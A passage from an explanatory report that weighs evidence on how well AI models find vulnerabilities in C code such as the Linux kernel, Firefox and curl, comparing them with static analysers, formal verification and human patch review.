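| Open-source projects, Mythos Preview, May | Over 1,000 projects | – | 6,202 rated high or critical | 1,094 of the 1,752 assessed | 75 |
| Linux, GPT-5.6 Sol, July | – | $513,690 | – | 166 privilege escalations | – |
| Linux, GPT-6 Cyber, October | 2.8 million lines | $1.21 million | 2,308 | 1,724 reproduced, 948 of them privilege escalations | 61 of the 948 |

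The largest number in each row is a poor basis for ranking models because the rows measure different things. The 6,202 for the open-source projects is the model's own estimate, while the 948 are flaws that agents demonstrated by running the kernel. "Confirmed" also has several meanings. In curl it means that the maintainers accepted a vulnerability, and in OpenAI's search it means that an attack worked on a test machine.

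The number of bugs found in Firefox depends heavily on what is counted. Mozilla accepted all 112 reports from Opus 4.6 as real bugs. Anthropic later reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The Firefox 148 figure was therefore at most 27, so at least 85 of the 112 reports were either bugs that Mozilla did not class as vulnerabilities or vulnerabilities that it fixed in other releases.

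None of these totals measures how many bugs the model missed. A search that finds 948 flaws might have found nearly all of them or one in ten. The cost per flaw doesn't measure this either, since it might be low because the model is very good at finding bugs or because the code has so many that even a weak search finds some.

The people who report the totals also choose which code to search. OpenAI's scouts picked the 7% of the kernel that seemed most promising. Scaling up from that 7% would give about 13,500 privilege-escalation flaws in the whole kernel, but the true number is surely much lower if the scouts chose well. Anthropic likewise starts with the files it expects to have the most bugs. Companies also decide which audits to publish, and they have little reason to announce a search that found little. The curl scan is the only one in the table whose results come from the software's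 maintainer, and those results are the least impressive.

The severity of the 948 is less in doubt, because a demonstrated privilege escalation doesn't depend on a model's opinion. OpenAI tested on an ordinary Linux distribution with its protections switched on, though how much a flaw matters still depends on whether other systems enable the same parts of the kernel. For the thousands of findings that Anthropic hadn't yet had checked, the only severity rating was the model's. The severity of GPT-6 Cyber's 81 new Firefox vulnerabilities is better supported, since Mozilla itself classified them as high severity, according to Bot Mutiny.

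The laboratories also sell the models. OpenAI announced *GPT‑6 Cyber* as a product one day after its report on the Linux search, and Anthropic's update on its thousand projects promotes Claude Security, a scanning tool for its business customers. This is no reason to think the numbers are false. Fixes in open-source projects are public, so outsiders can eventually check many of them, and maintainers would soon catch a company that invented bugs. But a company can make its model look good without misreporting anything, by choosing the budget, the targets and when to publish.

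### What overlap between finders could show

If two finders search the same code independently, you can estimate how many bugs a search missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one finder reports 100 real bugs and another reports 80, with 40 in common. The second finder found 40 of the first one's 100 bugs, which suggests that its recall is about 40%. If so, its 80 bugs are about 40% of the total, and the code has about 200. Together, the two finders found 140, so about 60 remain. If they had only 10 bugs in common, the same calculation would give a total of 800.

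The estimate assumes that all bugs are equally easy to find and that the finders work independently. Neither is quite true of AI models, which have similar training data and often similar harnesses. Two models tend to find the same easy bugs, which makes their overlap too large and the estimated total too small. If the finders concentrate on different files, the overlap is too small and the estimate too large. The method also misses any kind of bug that neither finder can detect, such as leaked references if both rely on a sanitizer.

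The best published figures on how many of the flaws found were already known come from OpenAI's search. Radar Digital reports that by the end of the ten days of running and analysis, 61 of the flaws already had fixes in the kernel, another 43 had patches in preparation, and 299 were under public discussion. The 299 are almost a third of the 948 flaws found, which matches the summary in Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. If no flaw falls into two of these groups, 403 of the 948 (43%) were publicly known in some form.

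At best, the 43% estimates the recall of everyone else, meaning the share of such flaws that other people and tools had found by then. It doesn't show that OpenAI found most of the flaws that existed. To estimate OpenAI's recall, one would need to know how many of the privilege-escalation flaws that others found in the same 2.8 million lines were also found by OpenAI's system. Radar Digital's account does not give that figure.

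Even as a measure of the others' recall, 43% could be too high or too low. OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports and proposed patches to the maintainers, and some of the discussion may have started with those. Radar Digital says only that the numbers "also reflect" independent work by Linux developers. But people may have reported some of the remaining 545 flaws privately, which would leave no public trace.

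Many others were searching the kernel at the same time, so a large overlap wouldn't be surprising. TechSpot (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had helped find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects, including Linux. The number of CVEs fixed per kernel release had risen to nearly 2,000, after several years at around 500. Single cases, such as the net/sched race that two searches found independently or the epoll race that Mythos Preview missed, aren't enough to calculate a rate, because finders seldom publish what they looked for and didn't find.

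A later search of the same code can also put an upper limit on the share of flaws that an earlier search found. Suppose the 948 flaws found in October were all in the kernel in July, and developers had fixed the 166 from the July search before October. The kernel then had at least 1,114 such flaws in July, and GPT-5.6 Sol found at most 15% of them. If developers had fixed none of the 166 and the October search found them all again, the limit would be 18%. Code added between July and October, or a different choice of files by the scouts, would raise these limits somewhat. Still, the July search almost certainly missed most of the flaws that a stronger model could find, although finding 166 root-level flaws in Linux would have seemed extraordinary a year earlier.

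GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 new high-severity vulnerabilities in Firefox months after Mozilla had fixed 271 with Mythos Preview, though some of the 81 may be in newer code. In curl, by contrast, the yield fell from a few hundred fixes with earlier tools to one vulnerability and about twenty bugs with Mythos Preview. But the earlier tools were used over months and the Mythos scan was a single report, so the drop doesn't show that curl is nearly free of bugs.

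## Comparison with static analysis

Developers had run static analysers on Linux and curl for years before AI models found the bugs described so far. By then, developers had fixed many of the errors that analysers report, so these discoveries don't show that models are the better tool. A fair comparison would run both on the same code, and few published tests do that.

### Strengths of each method

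A rule-based analyzer applies the same checks to every line it covers and normally gives the same warnings when rerun on the same code. It uses only processor time, so a project can rerun it after every change. A model's answer can differ between runs. In Heelan's test, o3 found a particular kernel bug in 8 of 100 runs on the same input.

A static analyser's rules find only the kinds of mistakes they were written to cover. *KNighter* (Yang, Zhao et al., 2025) gives the example of `devm_kzalloc`, a kernel function that allocates memory for a driver and returns a null pointer if it fails. Code that uses the result without checking for null can crash. Developers had fixed this mistake at least six times since 2017, but Smatch, an analyser written for the kernel, did not report it because it had no rule that the function can return null. A model can often work this out from the function's name,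 its documentation or the way other drivers call it. But names can also mislead a model, as when DeepSeek-R1 flagged a correct function because of the word "vulnerable" in a name.

The Linux kernel calls `devm_kzalloc` more than 7,000 times in about 5,400 files. Yang and colleagues argued that scanning the whole kernel with a model would be too expensive, at perhaps hundreds of dollars per thorough scan. That no longer looks too expensive for a single scan, since AISLE searched the FreeBSD kernel for less than $100 and OpenAI spent $1.2 million on 7% of Linux. The cost still matters for a check that has to run on every new patch.

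### CASTLE

*CASTLE* (Dubniczky, Horvát and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 static analysers, 2 formal verification tools and 10 language models on the same 250 C programs. Security experts wrote the programs by hand, ten for each of 25 types of error. In each group of ten, six contain exactly one vulnerability and four contain none. The programs range from 7 to 164 lines and average 42.

The table shows some of the results. ESBMC and CBMC are the verification tools.

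| Tool | Vulnerabilities found (of 150) | False reports | Clean programs with no report (of 100) | CASTLE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 126 | 73 | 60 | 977 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 148 | 166 | 41 | 956 |
| GPT-4o | 136 | 116 | 45 | 954 |
| ESBMC | 53 | 32 | 91 | 661 |
| CodeQL | 45 | 49 | 79 | 634 |
| GCC's built-in analyser | 41 | 93 | 76 | 559 |
| CBMC | 18 | 0 | 100 | 536 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 83 | 337 | 22 | 417 |
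| Clang Static Analyzer | 13 | 2 | 99 | 381 |
| Splint | 23 | 1,027 | 36 | −598 |

The larger models found about three times as many vulnerabilities as CodeQL, the best of the conventional analysers. (Dubniczky and colleagues report a recall of 78% for o3-mini, although 126 of 150 is 84%. For several tools, their counts of found and missed bugs add up to more than 150.)

The ranking depends on the scoring. A tool gets 5 points for naming the vulnerability and up to 5 more if the type of error is on a published list of the most dangerous ones. It gets 2 points for reporting nothing on a clean program and loses 1 for each false report. One correct find makes up for five to ten false reports, which favours tools that report a lot. Unlike the analysers, the models were also given these rules in their instructions, so they had an incentive to report doubtful cases.

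If these rates carried over to the earlier example of 20,000 functions with 100 vulnerable ones, o3-mini would find 84 of the bugs and flag about 8,000 harmless functions, so about 1% of its reports would be right. CodeQL would find 30 bugs and flag about 4,200 harmless functions. Clang Static Analyzer would find only 9 but flag about 200 harmless functions, so about 4% of its reports would be right. Clang's false-positive rate is based on a single clean program that it flagged, and the true rate could easily be five times higher. Still, a project with little time for review might reasonably prefer Clang, even though it has the lowest recall in the table.

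The programs are also artificial in ways that help models. Each one is complete, so the model never has to look in another file for a caller or a definition. Only about ten of the 25 types of error concern memory or concurrency. The rest include SQL injection and hard-coded passwords, which tools such as Clang Static Analyzer and CBMC were not built to find, so the results probably understate how well these tools detect memory errors. In a preliminary test, Dubniczky and colleagues merged several clean programs into one of more than 400 lines. The models tended to report errors that weren't there, and most could not reliably find a single vulnerability added to the program.

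The models date from early 2025, and current ones would surely do better. There seems to be no published test that runs current models and conventional analysers on the same real C code and checks the output of both.

De Wachter and colleagues made a more limited comparison, running Opengrep, an open-source rule engine, and their own harness on the cryptography library OpenSSL. Opengrep took about half a minute and produced 554 warnings, 468 of them from one rule about calls to `memset` that a compiler might remove. The harness took about five and a half minutes and produced a ranked list of 139 entries covering 121 functions. Only 33 of Opengrep's warnings fell inside those functions, so the two tools mostly flagged different code. The researchers did not check either set of results for real bugs, so the test measured time and volume of output but not quality.

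### Could an analyser have caught the NFS overflow?

The 23-year-old overflow in the kernel's NFS server seems like a bug that a static analysis rule could find, because the server copies variable-length data into a fixed-size buffer. Nobody seems to have published results from running an analyser on the old code, but related results suggest how useful a warning would have been.

One of De Wachter and colleagues' search programs looks for this pattern. In a random sample of 40 places that its first version flagged, reviewers considered one worth pursuing. After the researchers revised the program and had the model rank its output, 14 of the top 40 were worth pursuing. But that list included the project they had used to check the program, and without it the figure was 4 of 24. These were only leads, and some probably turned out to be harmless.

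A more careful rule would warn only if outside data controls the length. Li and Pei (2025) wrote such a rule for CodeQL in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part II*. The rule follows data from user requests to places in Linux drivers where a wrong value could cause an out-of-bounds access. One of its 24 warnings was a real bug. They also tested SUTURE, a research tool that can follow a value that one call stores and another call uses. Finding the NFS bug requires this, because the oversized identifier arrives with one client's lock request and is copied into the reply to another client. Of SUTURE's 251 warnings on Android drivers, 24 were real.

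The claim that static analysers would have caught the NFS bug is plausible if "caught" means that they would have issued a warning. Someone would still have had to pick it out from perhaps ten to forty times as many harmless warnings, and then discover that a lock owner's identifier can be 1,024 bytes long.

### Analysers that propose and models that judge

One way to combine the two methods is to let an analyser over-report and have a model sort the warnings. The analyser covers the whole codebase, and the model reads only the code around each warning. REVELIO uses a light version of this, marking unchecked function parameters before a model reads the file.

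*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, LLift, which looks for Linux kernel code that uses a variable before giving it a value. An existing tool, UBITect, had already searched the kernel in two stages. A fast analysis flagged about 140,000 possible errors, and a slower one tried to work out which could really happen. The slower stage ran out of time or memory on about 40% of its cases, which UBITect dropped.

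LLift gave the dropped cases to a language model in steps:

1. The model finds the function that is supposed to set the variable.
2. It works out what must be true when the program reaches the use. For example, code that reads four numbers with `sscanf` may use them only if `sscanf` returned at least 4.
3. It reads the function and decides whether the variable always has a value under that condition. If it needs the code of another function, it can ask for it.
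4. If the variable might not have a value, LLift reports a possible bug.

LLift reduced nearly 1,000 cases to 26 reports for a person to read, and half of those were real, previously unknown bugs. It also kept every bug that UBITect had found earlier. But nobody had checked all the other cases by hand, so LLift may have dismissed real bugs among them.

Li and Pei's BugLens applies the idea to warnings about untrusted data. The model first judges whether the suspicious value could do harm if an attacker could set it to anything and the code had no checks. If so, it collects the checks along the path and assesses whether they prevent the error. With OpenAI's o3-mini, BugLens reduced SUTURE's 251 warnings to 33 and kept all 24 real bugs, raising precision from 10% to about 72%. People had wrongly dismissed four of those 24 bugs in an earlier manual review.

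The guidance mattered a lot. Li and Pei tested o3-mini on 120 of the warnings, 22 of which were real bugs. When they asked only whether each warning was correct, the model missed 18 of the 22. The full procedure did not work equally well with every model. Gemini 2.5 Pro still missed 12 of the real bugs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed 13.

Newer models have not solved this problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) retested BugLens on 200 warnings about Android drivers, 40 of which were real bugs. BugLens dismissed 14 of the real bugs with GPT-5.5, 14 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 17 with GLM-5.1. That is more than a third with each model, whereas BugLens had appeared to dismiss none in the earlier test. The two tests aren't identical, since the new one uses a larger set of real bugs and leaves out BugLens's first step.

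Their explanation is that confirming a bug and dismissing one are different tasks. To confirm a bug, it is enough to find one way to trigger it. To dismiss a warning, one has to rule out every way. One of their examples, which the vendor has fixed, is in audio code for Qualcomm chips. Simplified, it looks like this:

```c
int items[16];

if (value > 16)          /* value is a 64-bit number from the user */
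    return -EINVAL;
int n = value;           /* n has only 32 bits */
for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
    items[i] = input[i];
```

The check that appears to keep the loop inside the array lets through certain large negative numbers. These become 17 when the program truncates them to 32 bits, and the loop then writes past the end of the array. An earlier model-based filter and a manual review had both dismissed this warning.

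EVIDENT uses a static analyser, Frama-C/Eva, to decide whether a warning can be dismissed, rather than leaving that to the model. The model writes a small C program that sets up the necessary data and calls the suspicious code, and Frama-C/Eva works out the values each variable could have. The analyser is designed to overestimate what can happen, so if it finds no possible error, the small program has none. But the model might write a program that leaves out the dangerous case, for example by limiting `value` to the range 0 to 16. EVIDENT therefore makes the model give such inputs the full range of their type, and checks that the program reaches the suspicious line along the reported path. If a check fails and the model can't repair the program, the warning stays.

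The table shows the results with GPT-5.5. The last two columns follow from the published counts.

| System | False alarms dismissed (of 160) | Real bugs dismissed (of 40) | Warnings left to read | Share of those that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 124 | 18 | 58 | 38% |
| Codex, told to avoid missing bugs | 123 | 11 | 66 | 44% |
| BugLens | 127 | 14 | 59 | 44% |
| EVIDENT | 102 | 0 | 98 | 41% |

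EVIDENT leaves 39 more warnings to read than BugLens but keeps 14 more real bugs, which would be a good trade for most maintainers. With the three other models, EVIDENT dismissed 78 to 98 false alarms and again dismissed no real bugs.

Zero misses in 40 bugs are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 9%. The rate could be higher on unfamiliar code, because 39 of the 40 bugs come from two groups of drivers, and Li, Zhou and colleagues developed the checks on programs that another model had written for the same 200 warnings. A further experiment does support their main argument. When they gave Eva's results to GPT-5.5 and let it make the final decision, it dismissed four real bugs, three of them because it misunderstood how C handles integers, and it removed four fewer false alarms than EVIDENT did.

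### From one fixed bug to others like it

The second kind of combination starts with a bug that developers have already fixed. The same mistake often exists elsewhere, because people fix the case they encountered and don't search for others. BugStone, a system from Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *One Bug, Hundreds Behind*, does this search in the Linux kernel. It works as follows:

1. BugStone takes a fix and adds the complete function that the fix changed.
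2. A model turns the fix into a short rule, such as "this function can return null, so check the result before using it".
3. A simple analyser lists every place in the kernel that calls the function in question.
4. A model reads the function around each place and judges whether it breaks the rule.
5. People review what the model flags.

The analyser found 197 uses of `create_singlethread_workqueue`, a kernel macro that can return null. The model flagged 10 new cases. Four of these broke the rule, and three of the four were bugs like the original.

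Wu and colleagues then applied 135 rules to the whole kernel, and the analyser listed 148,664 places to check. The model, a version of Llama 4, flagged 22,568 of them. They reviewed a random sample of 400 flagged places and confirmed that 246, or 61.5%, broke a rule (95% interval about 57% to 66%). If that share holds for the rest, about 13,900 of the flagged places do.

The 13,900 additional violations are not all security bugs. Of the 246 in the sample, 22 risked an invalid pointer access and 80 could leak memory, references or other resources. Another 85 were type errors, such as storing a number in a type that is too small, and the rest were mostly minor problems such as slow code. Some violations are harmless. For example, one function doesn't free memory when it fails, but its callers do. Kernel maintainers also told the researchers that some start-up code ignores errors on purpose.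 The sample therefore suggests perhaps a few thousand possible memory or resource errors, though how many of them matter is unknown.

BugStone was much more precise on a benchmark of known bugs (92%) than in the kernel, mostly because bugs were rarer in the kernel. Half the benchmark examples were buggy, while the kernel had roughly ten correct places for every faulty one. BugStone wrongly flagged about 6% of the correct places in the kernel and, the published figures imply, about 7% of the correct examples in the benchmark.

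The benchmark also shows how much a precise question helps. It contains vulnerable/patched pairs, like the single-function tests described earlier. Llama 4 got 17% of the pairs right when Wu and colleagues only asked whether the code had a bug, and 79% when they gave it the rule. OpenAI's o4-mini improved from 37% to 83%. These bugs are easier than most, because the benchmark consists of mistakes that developers repeated, and most of the rules only require checking a return value or cleaning up after a failure. BugStone reads one function at a time, so it can't handle a use-after-free that involves several functions or threads.

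KNighter, a system by Yang and colleagues, uses a model to write checkers for Clang Static Analyzer. The model describes the mistake that a fix corrected, plans how to detect it, and writes the checker. KNighter accepts the checker only if it flags the code before the fix and not after it. Models usually fail this test when they judge code themselves. KNighter then runs the checker on the kernel and has a model revise it if too many reports are false.

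KNighter produced 37 usable checkers from 61 fixes. About 35% of their reports were false. The checkers found 92 new bugs that had been in the kernel for an average of 4.3 years, and developers confirmed 77 and fixed 57. The checker for `devm_kzalloc` found three of the new bugs. BugStone needs a model call at every place it examines, while a finished KNighter checker costs almost nothing to run again. *ARQ* (2026) applies a similar idea to CodeQL, with an agent that refines its queries for C and C++.

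### Checkers for reference counts and memory charges

For reference counts and memory charges, rule-based checkers are still the baseline. Bai and colleagues list several in their survey, including CID and MANTA.

CID looks for reference-counting errors by comparing how different parts of the kernel raise and lower the same kind of count, and treats code that differs from the rest as suspect. This removes the need to write a rule for each object. The method works poorly if most of the code contains the same mistake, or if a function differs for a good reason.

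MANTA looks for missing memory charges. The Linux kernel often charges an allocation to a group of processes only if the programmer sets a flag. A program can list every allocation without the flag fairly easily, but deciding which ones matter is harder, because many happen once at start-up and need no charge. The important ones are those a user can trigger repeatedly, and to find them the checker has to trace calls from user requests to the allocation.

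Models have done poorly at finding these errors in published tests. The agents that Xue and colleagues tested rarely identified a memory leak, whereas most of DrvHorn's reports of reference-count bugs were right. The two tests measured different things, though. The agents had to find one particular bug, while DrvHorn's figure covers only the reports it made, and nobody knows how many bugs it missed.

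Models do better when they are given the rule to check. Three of BugStone's rules concern functions that raise a reference count even when they fail. One such function, `pm_runtime_get_sync`, has caused more than 90 bugs, although the kernel calls it in only a few hundred places. On 117 known cases of this type, the model found 91.5% of the bugs with a precision of 88%.

### AI analysers on curl

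curl's experience in 2025 is probably the best real example of AI analysers searching code after years of conventional analysis. Stenberg (2025), in *A new breed of analyzers*, traces curl's code back to 1996. Its developers ran several ordinary static analysers all the time, used the strictest compiler warnings and had fuzzed the code for years, as he notes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*.

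In the autumn of 2025, curl received lists of possible problems from AI tools, mainly those of ZeroPath and AISLE. The tools found memory leaks, violations of network protocols and logic errors that conventional analysers had missed. According to Stenberg's weekly message of 17 October 2025, the team worked through 809 reported issues and fixed the roughly 120 (about 15%) that were real problems. He thought the easy ones were mostly done. On 13 December he reported that AI-powered tools had found all three curl vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

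This is good evidence that the AI tools find bugs that conventional analysers miss, but it doesn't show which method would find more in code that neither has searched. If AI tools had searched curl first, the conventional analysers might have produced a similar list of new bugs. The 15% precision was no better than some noisy analysers achieve, and the team had to read nearly 700 reports that led to no fix.

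Stenberg notes that AI tools have the advantage of not needing to build the program. Many static analysers check the code only as it is compiled for one operating system with one set of options, so they miss the parts those options disable. A model can read all of the code, but this can also cause false reports. Li, Zhou and colleagues describe a driver warning that was wrong because a build option had disabled the code. Eva detected this from the compiled configuration, but someone reading the source would have had to find the option.

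### What formal verification guarantees

When a static analyser or a model reports nothing, the code may still have bugs. Formal verification can show that a certain kind of error is impossible for any input, but the result holds only for the specified code and property, and it depends on the verification tool being correct. Dubniczky and colleagues filed several bug reports against one such tool, ESBMC, because of its false reports in the CASTLE test.

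*Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes an attempt to verify a small piece of the kernel that reads the video format descriptions sent by USB cameras. This code had two public vulnerabilities sixteen years apart, both now fixed. In the second, CVE-2024-53104, the kernel counted the entries to decide how much memory to allocate, then wrote more entries than it had counted.

Klaus's team at the company Runtime Verification copied the C code out of the kernel and rewrote it in Rust, a language whose compiler prevents most memory errors. They translated the Rust version into the proof language Lean and proved that no input can cause undefined behaviour, which includes out-of-bounds writes, and that the count is never lower than the number of entries written. They have not finished proving that the Rust version handles every valid description without stopping with an error.

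AI models helped at every step, including the proofs. Using a model to write proofs is safer than asking it whether code is correct, because Lean rejects wrong proofs. One AI prover found a counterexample to a statement the team had thought was obvious. Most of the time went into finding a way to reason about the program's loops.

The proof covers the Rust version, but the kernel still runs the C version. To compare them, the team gave both the same inputs and found no differences in 54,019 runs, which is strong evidence, but not proof, that they behave alike.

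The comparison also turned up an error that the memory-safety proof does not cover. The code calculates the size of a video frame in 32 bits, and for some descriptions the result doesn't fit, so the kernel records a size that is far too small or even zero. This doesn't cause an out-of-bounds write, because later code takes its limits from the memory actually allocated. The team noticed the error only because their test had compiled the C code without one of the kernel's settings, so the two versions gave different results, whereas with the right setting both gave the same wrong number.

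## Comparison with human audit

Few controlled trials give people and AI models the same C code, and there seems to be no published one on memory safety or locking. One obstacle is the time auditors would need. Gong and colleagues often needed several hours to judge a single change to concurrent code. At three hours per change, 20 auditors judging 30 changes each would need 1,800 hours in total, and few people are skilled enough at this work for the results to be useful.

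### Trials of people with and without a model

A few experiments have instead compared people who had a model's help with people who didn't. The most careful one, *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026), studied reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled form. The 24 experts and 24 novices each worked on two challenge programs, reading C-like code that a decompiler had reconstructed. For one program, chosen at random, they also had a model that could summarise functions, suggest names and point out possible vulnerabilities. The researchers then graded the participants' written explanations of their solutions.

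With the model, the novices' rate of comprehension rose by about 98%, matching the experts' rate. The experts hardly improved. In some cases the model misled them, mainly when they asked it to identify vulnerabilities. Participants recognised well-known algorithms up to 2.4 times faster with the model.

These results may not carry over to auditing C source. Decompiled code has lost its names and comments, so a model that supplies plausible ones helps more than it would with source code. The planted flaws also included weak cryptography and path traversal, according to EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a summary by one of the institutes involved. Basque and colleagues recruited participants in 2024 and 2025, so the models in the study are also old.

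*Large Language Models for Secure Code Assessment* (Dozono, Gasiba and Stocco, 2024) reports a smaller trial with 22 professional developers. Those who used a model-based assistant in their code editor were twice as accurate at finding vulnerabilities as a control group and took half the time. The study covered several programming languages and used models from 2024.

In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) plan a trial of vulnerability repair in Python with 60 freelance developers. Each will fix two programs with a model and two without, and hidden tests will check whether the fixes remove the flaws. So far they have published a pilot with eight PhD students and a small model, GPT-4o mini. The students took 13.8 minutes per task with the model and 15.6 without. They passed all the security tests in 8 of 16 attempts with the model and 7 of 16 without, which is no real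 difference. Two fixes made without the model, and none made with it, passed the ordinary tests but left the flaw in place, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

### What the old bugs show

Most claims that models now outdo human auditors rest on old bugs, such as the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's TCP code, the 23-year-old overflow in the Linux NFS server and the 15-year-old GhostLock. Everyone who read the code missed these bugs, but a bug's age is weak evidence of how many hours people spent looking for it. A reviewer may have read a function closely only once, when the project accepted it, with no audit since.

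The list is also one-sided, because it contains only bugs that people missed and a model found. A fair comparison would include the bugs that people found and the model missed, such as the second epoll race.

Some accounts describe how thoroughly the code had already been checked. On Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, a page about the security company's work with OpenAI's models, one maintainer writes that several of the bugs found were old and had been missed by multiple security audits and an extensive search with language models. Another maintainer's project had paid for an audit the year before and had received countless AI-assisted reports since, yet the work with Trail of Bits found nine new vulnerabilities in four days. The company chose which comments to publish, so they show that this work can find bugs that earlier audits missed, but not how often it does.

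There is one large data set on outside researchers and model-equipped teams searching the same companies' software. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a group of large American firms early access to Mythos Preview. The number of vulnerabilities these firms disclosed more than doubled relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms, which had no access. Independent researchers, who sell their findings through bug bounties, had no access either. Those who had previously worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code.

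Perhaps the firms' own teams found the bugs first, or perhaps researchers expected them to and went elsewhere. The jump in reports about other software suggests that many researchers moved, and they were about as likely as before to be active in any given month. The researchers could use every public model, so this isn't a comparison of people with machines. The software was also in many languages besides C.

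### Model review of kernel patches

The best measurement of how well a model finds bugs that human reviewers missed comes from the Linux kernel. Developers propose changes by email, and other developers review them before a maintainer accepts them. Sashiko, a system maintained by Google, reads the proposed patches and the surrounding code in several stages, including one for object lifetimes and one for locking.

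When developers fix a kernel bug, they often add a "Fixes:" line that names the commit that introduced it. These lines identify patches that were accepted despite containing bugs. According to Sashiko's documentation, the system found 53.6% of the bugs addressed by the 1,000 most recent fixes of this kind, without any filtering, using Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 1,000 cases, the 95% interval is about 50% to 57%.

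The test doesn't show that Sashiko finds more bugs than human reviewers, although the documentation calls the result in some sense already above the human level because human reviewers had missed all of these bugs. Suppose a batch of patches contains 100 bugs and human reviewers catch 80 of them. Sashiko would then find about 11 of the remaining 20, but the test doesn't show how many of the 80 it would also have found. If it found half of those, its total would be 51, far fewer than the reviewers found. The result does suggest that Sashiko, as a second reviewer, could catch about half of the bugs that human reviewers now miss, provided that developers read its comments and act on the right ones. This is much better than the 11% of fully correct runs in Xue and colleagues' kernel test, but the tasks differ. A patch reviewer gets a few changed lines to look at, and every patch in this test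 was known to contain a bug.

It is also unclear how much human review these patches had received. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni et al., 2026) cites a figure that 55% of kernel patches got no response over the past year. Accepted patches at least had a maintainer's approval, but a maintainer with hundreds of patches waiting may not have read each one closely.

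Estimates of Sashiko's false positives vary more. Its developers put the rate well within 20%, based on limited manual checks, and say that most of those cases fall in a gray zone. An evaluation that Wu, Ni and colleagues cite found that 16 of 48 review threads (33%) were incorrect, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 48%. Andrew Morton, a maintainer in the kernel's memory-management group, pointed to a hit rate of about 60% on real bugs. Lorenzo Stoakes, another maintainer there, objected that this figure counts whole reviews, so the share of correct individual comments must be lower. The blog post *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, summarises the exchange.

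Based on the data in that post, the precision per comment is probably between a quarter and 60%. The author extracted 466 findings from 204 reviews, or about 2.3 per review. If 60% of reviews contained a real bug and each of those had only one correct comment, about a quarter of all comments would be right. If every comment in those reviews was right, the share would be 60%, assuming that reviews with and without a real bug have about the same number of comments.

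The author sorted the findings by subject, using about 50 text patterns, but did not check whether they were correct. About 72% were about the submitted patch, 12% about how it interacts with existing code, and 9% about older bugs nearby. Findings about older bugs were concentrated in 19% of the reviews, where they took up 28% of the text on average. A developer who makes a small fix in an old file may therefore receive a report about someone else's race condition and be implicitly expected to deal with it. The author also found almost no repeated findings across Sashiko's reviews, despite having suspected that they were common.

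Morton wanted to require patch authors to respond to Sashiko's comments, and LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* reports that Stoakes and other maintainers objected. In a comment on that article, *Everyone insane or what?*, pbonzini (2026) wrote, however, that most developers he had talked to found the false positive rate acceptable. He compared the effort to answering a maintainer's review, and noted that human reviewers also raise points that turn out to be wrong and "we just call them questions instead". Sashiko had found six things worth changing in one of his own patch series. Tso (2026), in *Re: Stop false review statements*, reports that the ext4 file system's developers decided to welcome Sashiko on the same terms as an earlier Intel testing service, which was useful enough that people put up with its faults.

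Wu, Ni and colleagues measured what happens to the reports after they reach the mailing lists. They compared a month of emails from Sashiko with those from syzbot, a fuzzing service that reports observed crashes. They also took 100 recent Sashiko reviews that described a problem, triggered the reported failure for 49, and sent the evidence to the developers.

| Type of report | Got a reply | Confirmed as a bug | Confirmed, as a share of replies |
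|---|---|---|---|
| Sashiko, text only | 21.2% | 9.3% | 44% |
| syzbot, crash report | 19.5% | 16.4% | 84% |
| Sashiko, with a program that triggers the failure | 71.4% | 69.4% | 97% |

The 9.3% isn't Sashiko's precision, because most emails got no reply and a developer may correct the patch without answering. The jump to 69.4% is also partly due to selection. Wu, Ni and colleagues sent evidence only for the 49 reviews they could reproduce, which were already more likely to be right. Maintainers confirmed 34 of them, or 34% of the original 100 reviews. That is still well above 9.3%, so a working demonstration does seem to get developers to answer.

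One way to reduce false positives is to give the model rules to check, as BugStone does. *Learning From Developers* (2026) examines ten years of patch review in the kernel's memory subsystem and presents FLINT, a rule-based checker that uses a language model. FLINT's false positive rate was 1.6 times lower than that of the comparison approach.

### Experts working with models

Heelan was an early advocate of using models to help experts. Willison quotes his view that models won't replace expert vulnerability researchers but can make them "significantly more efficient and effective". In his own search, he chose the code, described it for the model, told it what type of bug to look for and sifted its reports. Some of those reports explained why his first fix for the login bug was not enough.

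The largest published example of such teamwork is OpenAI's Patch the Planet, which curl joined in June 2026. In its first week, dozens of Trail of Bits engineers worked with models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber on 19 open-source projects, including Python and the cryptography library RustCrypto. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports 51 public issues and 64 pull requests (proposed code changes), 37 of them already merged. The pull requests include new tests, release tooling and features as well as bug fixes, so their total doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities the teams found.

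The clearest time saving was in building test tools. For zlib, a C compression library, GPT-5.5-Cyber set up a complete fuzzing campaign in under a day, with sanitizer builds and test drivers for a dozen entry points. Trail of Bits estimates that one of its fuzzing experts would have needed two to three weeks. The model chose fuzzing as a better use of its budget than reading source code that so many people had already reviewed.

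OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that engineers reviewed every security issue by hand because the models produce many false positives. Trail of Bits found that models rate everything as critical unless told otherwise. Generic filters helped only up to a point, and documents stating what a particular project does and doesn't protect against helped more. One maintainer said that other AI-generated reports were usually right that there was a bug but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project".

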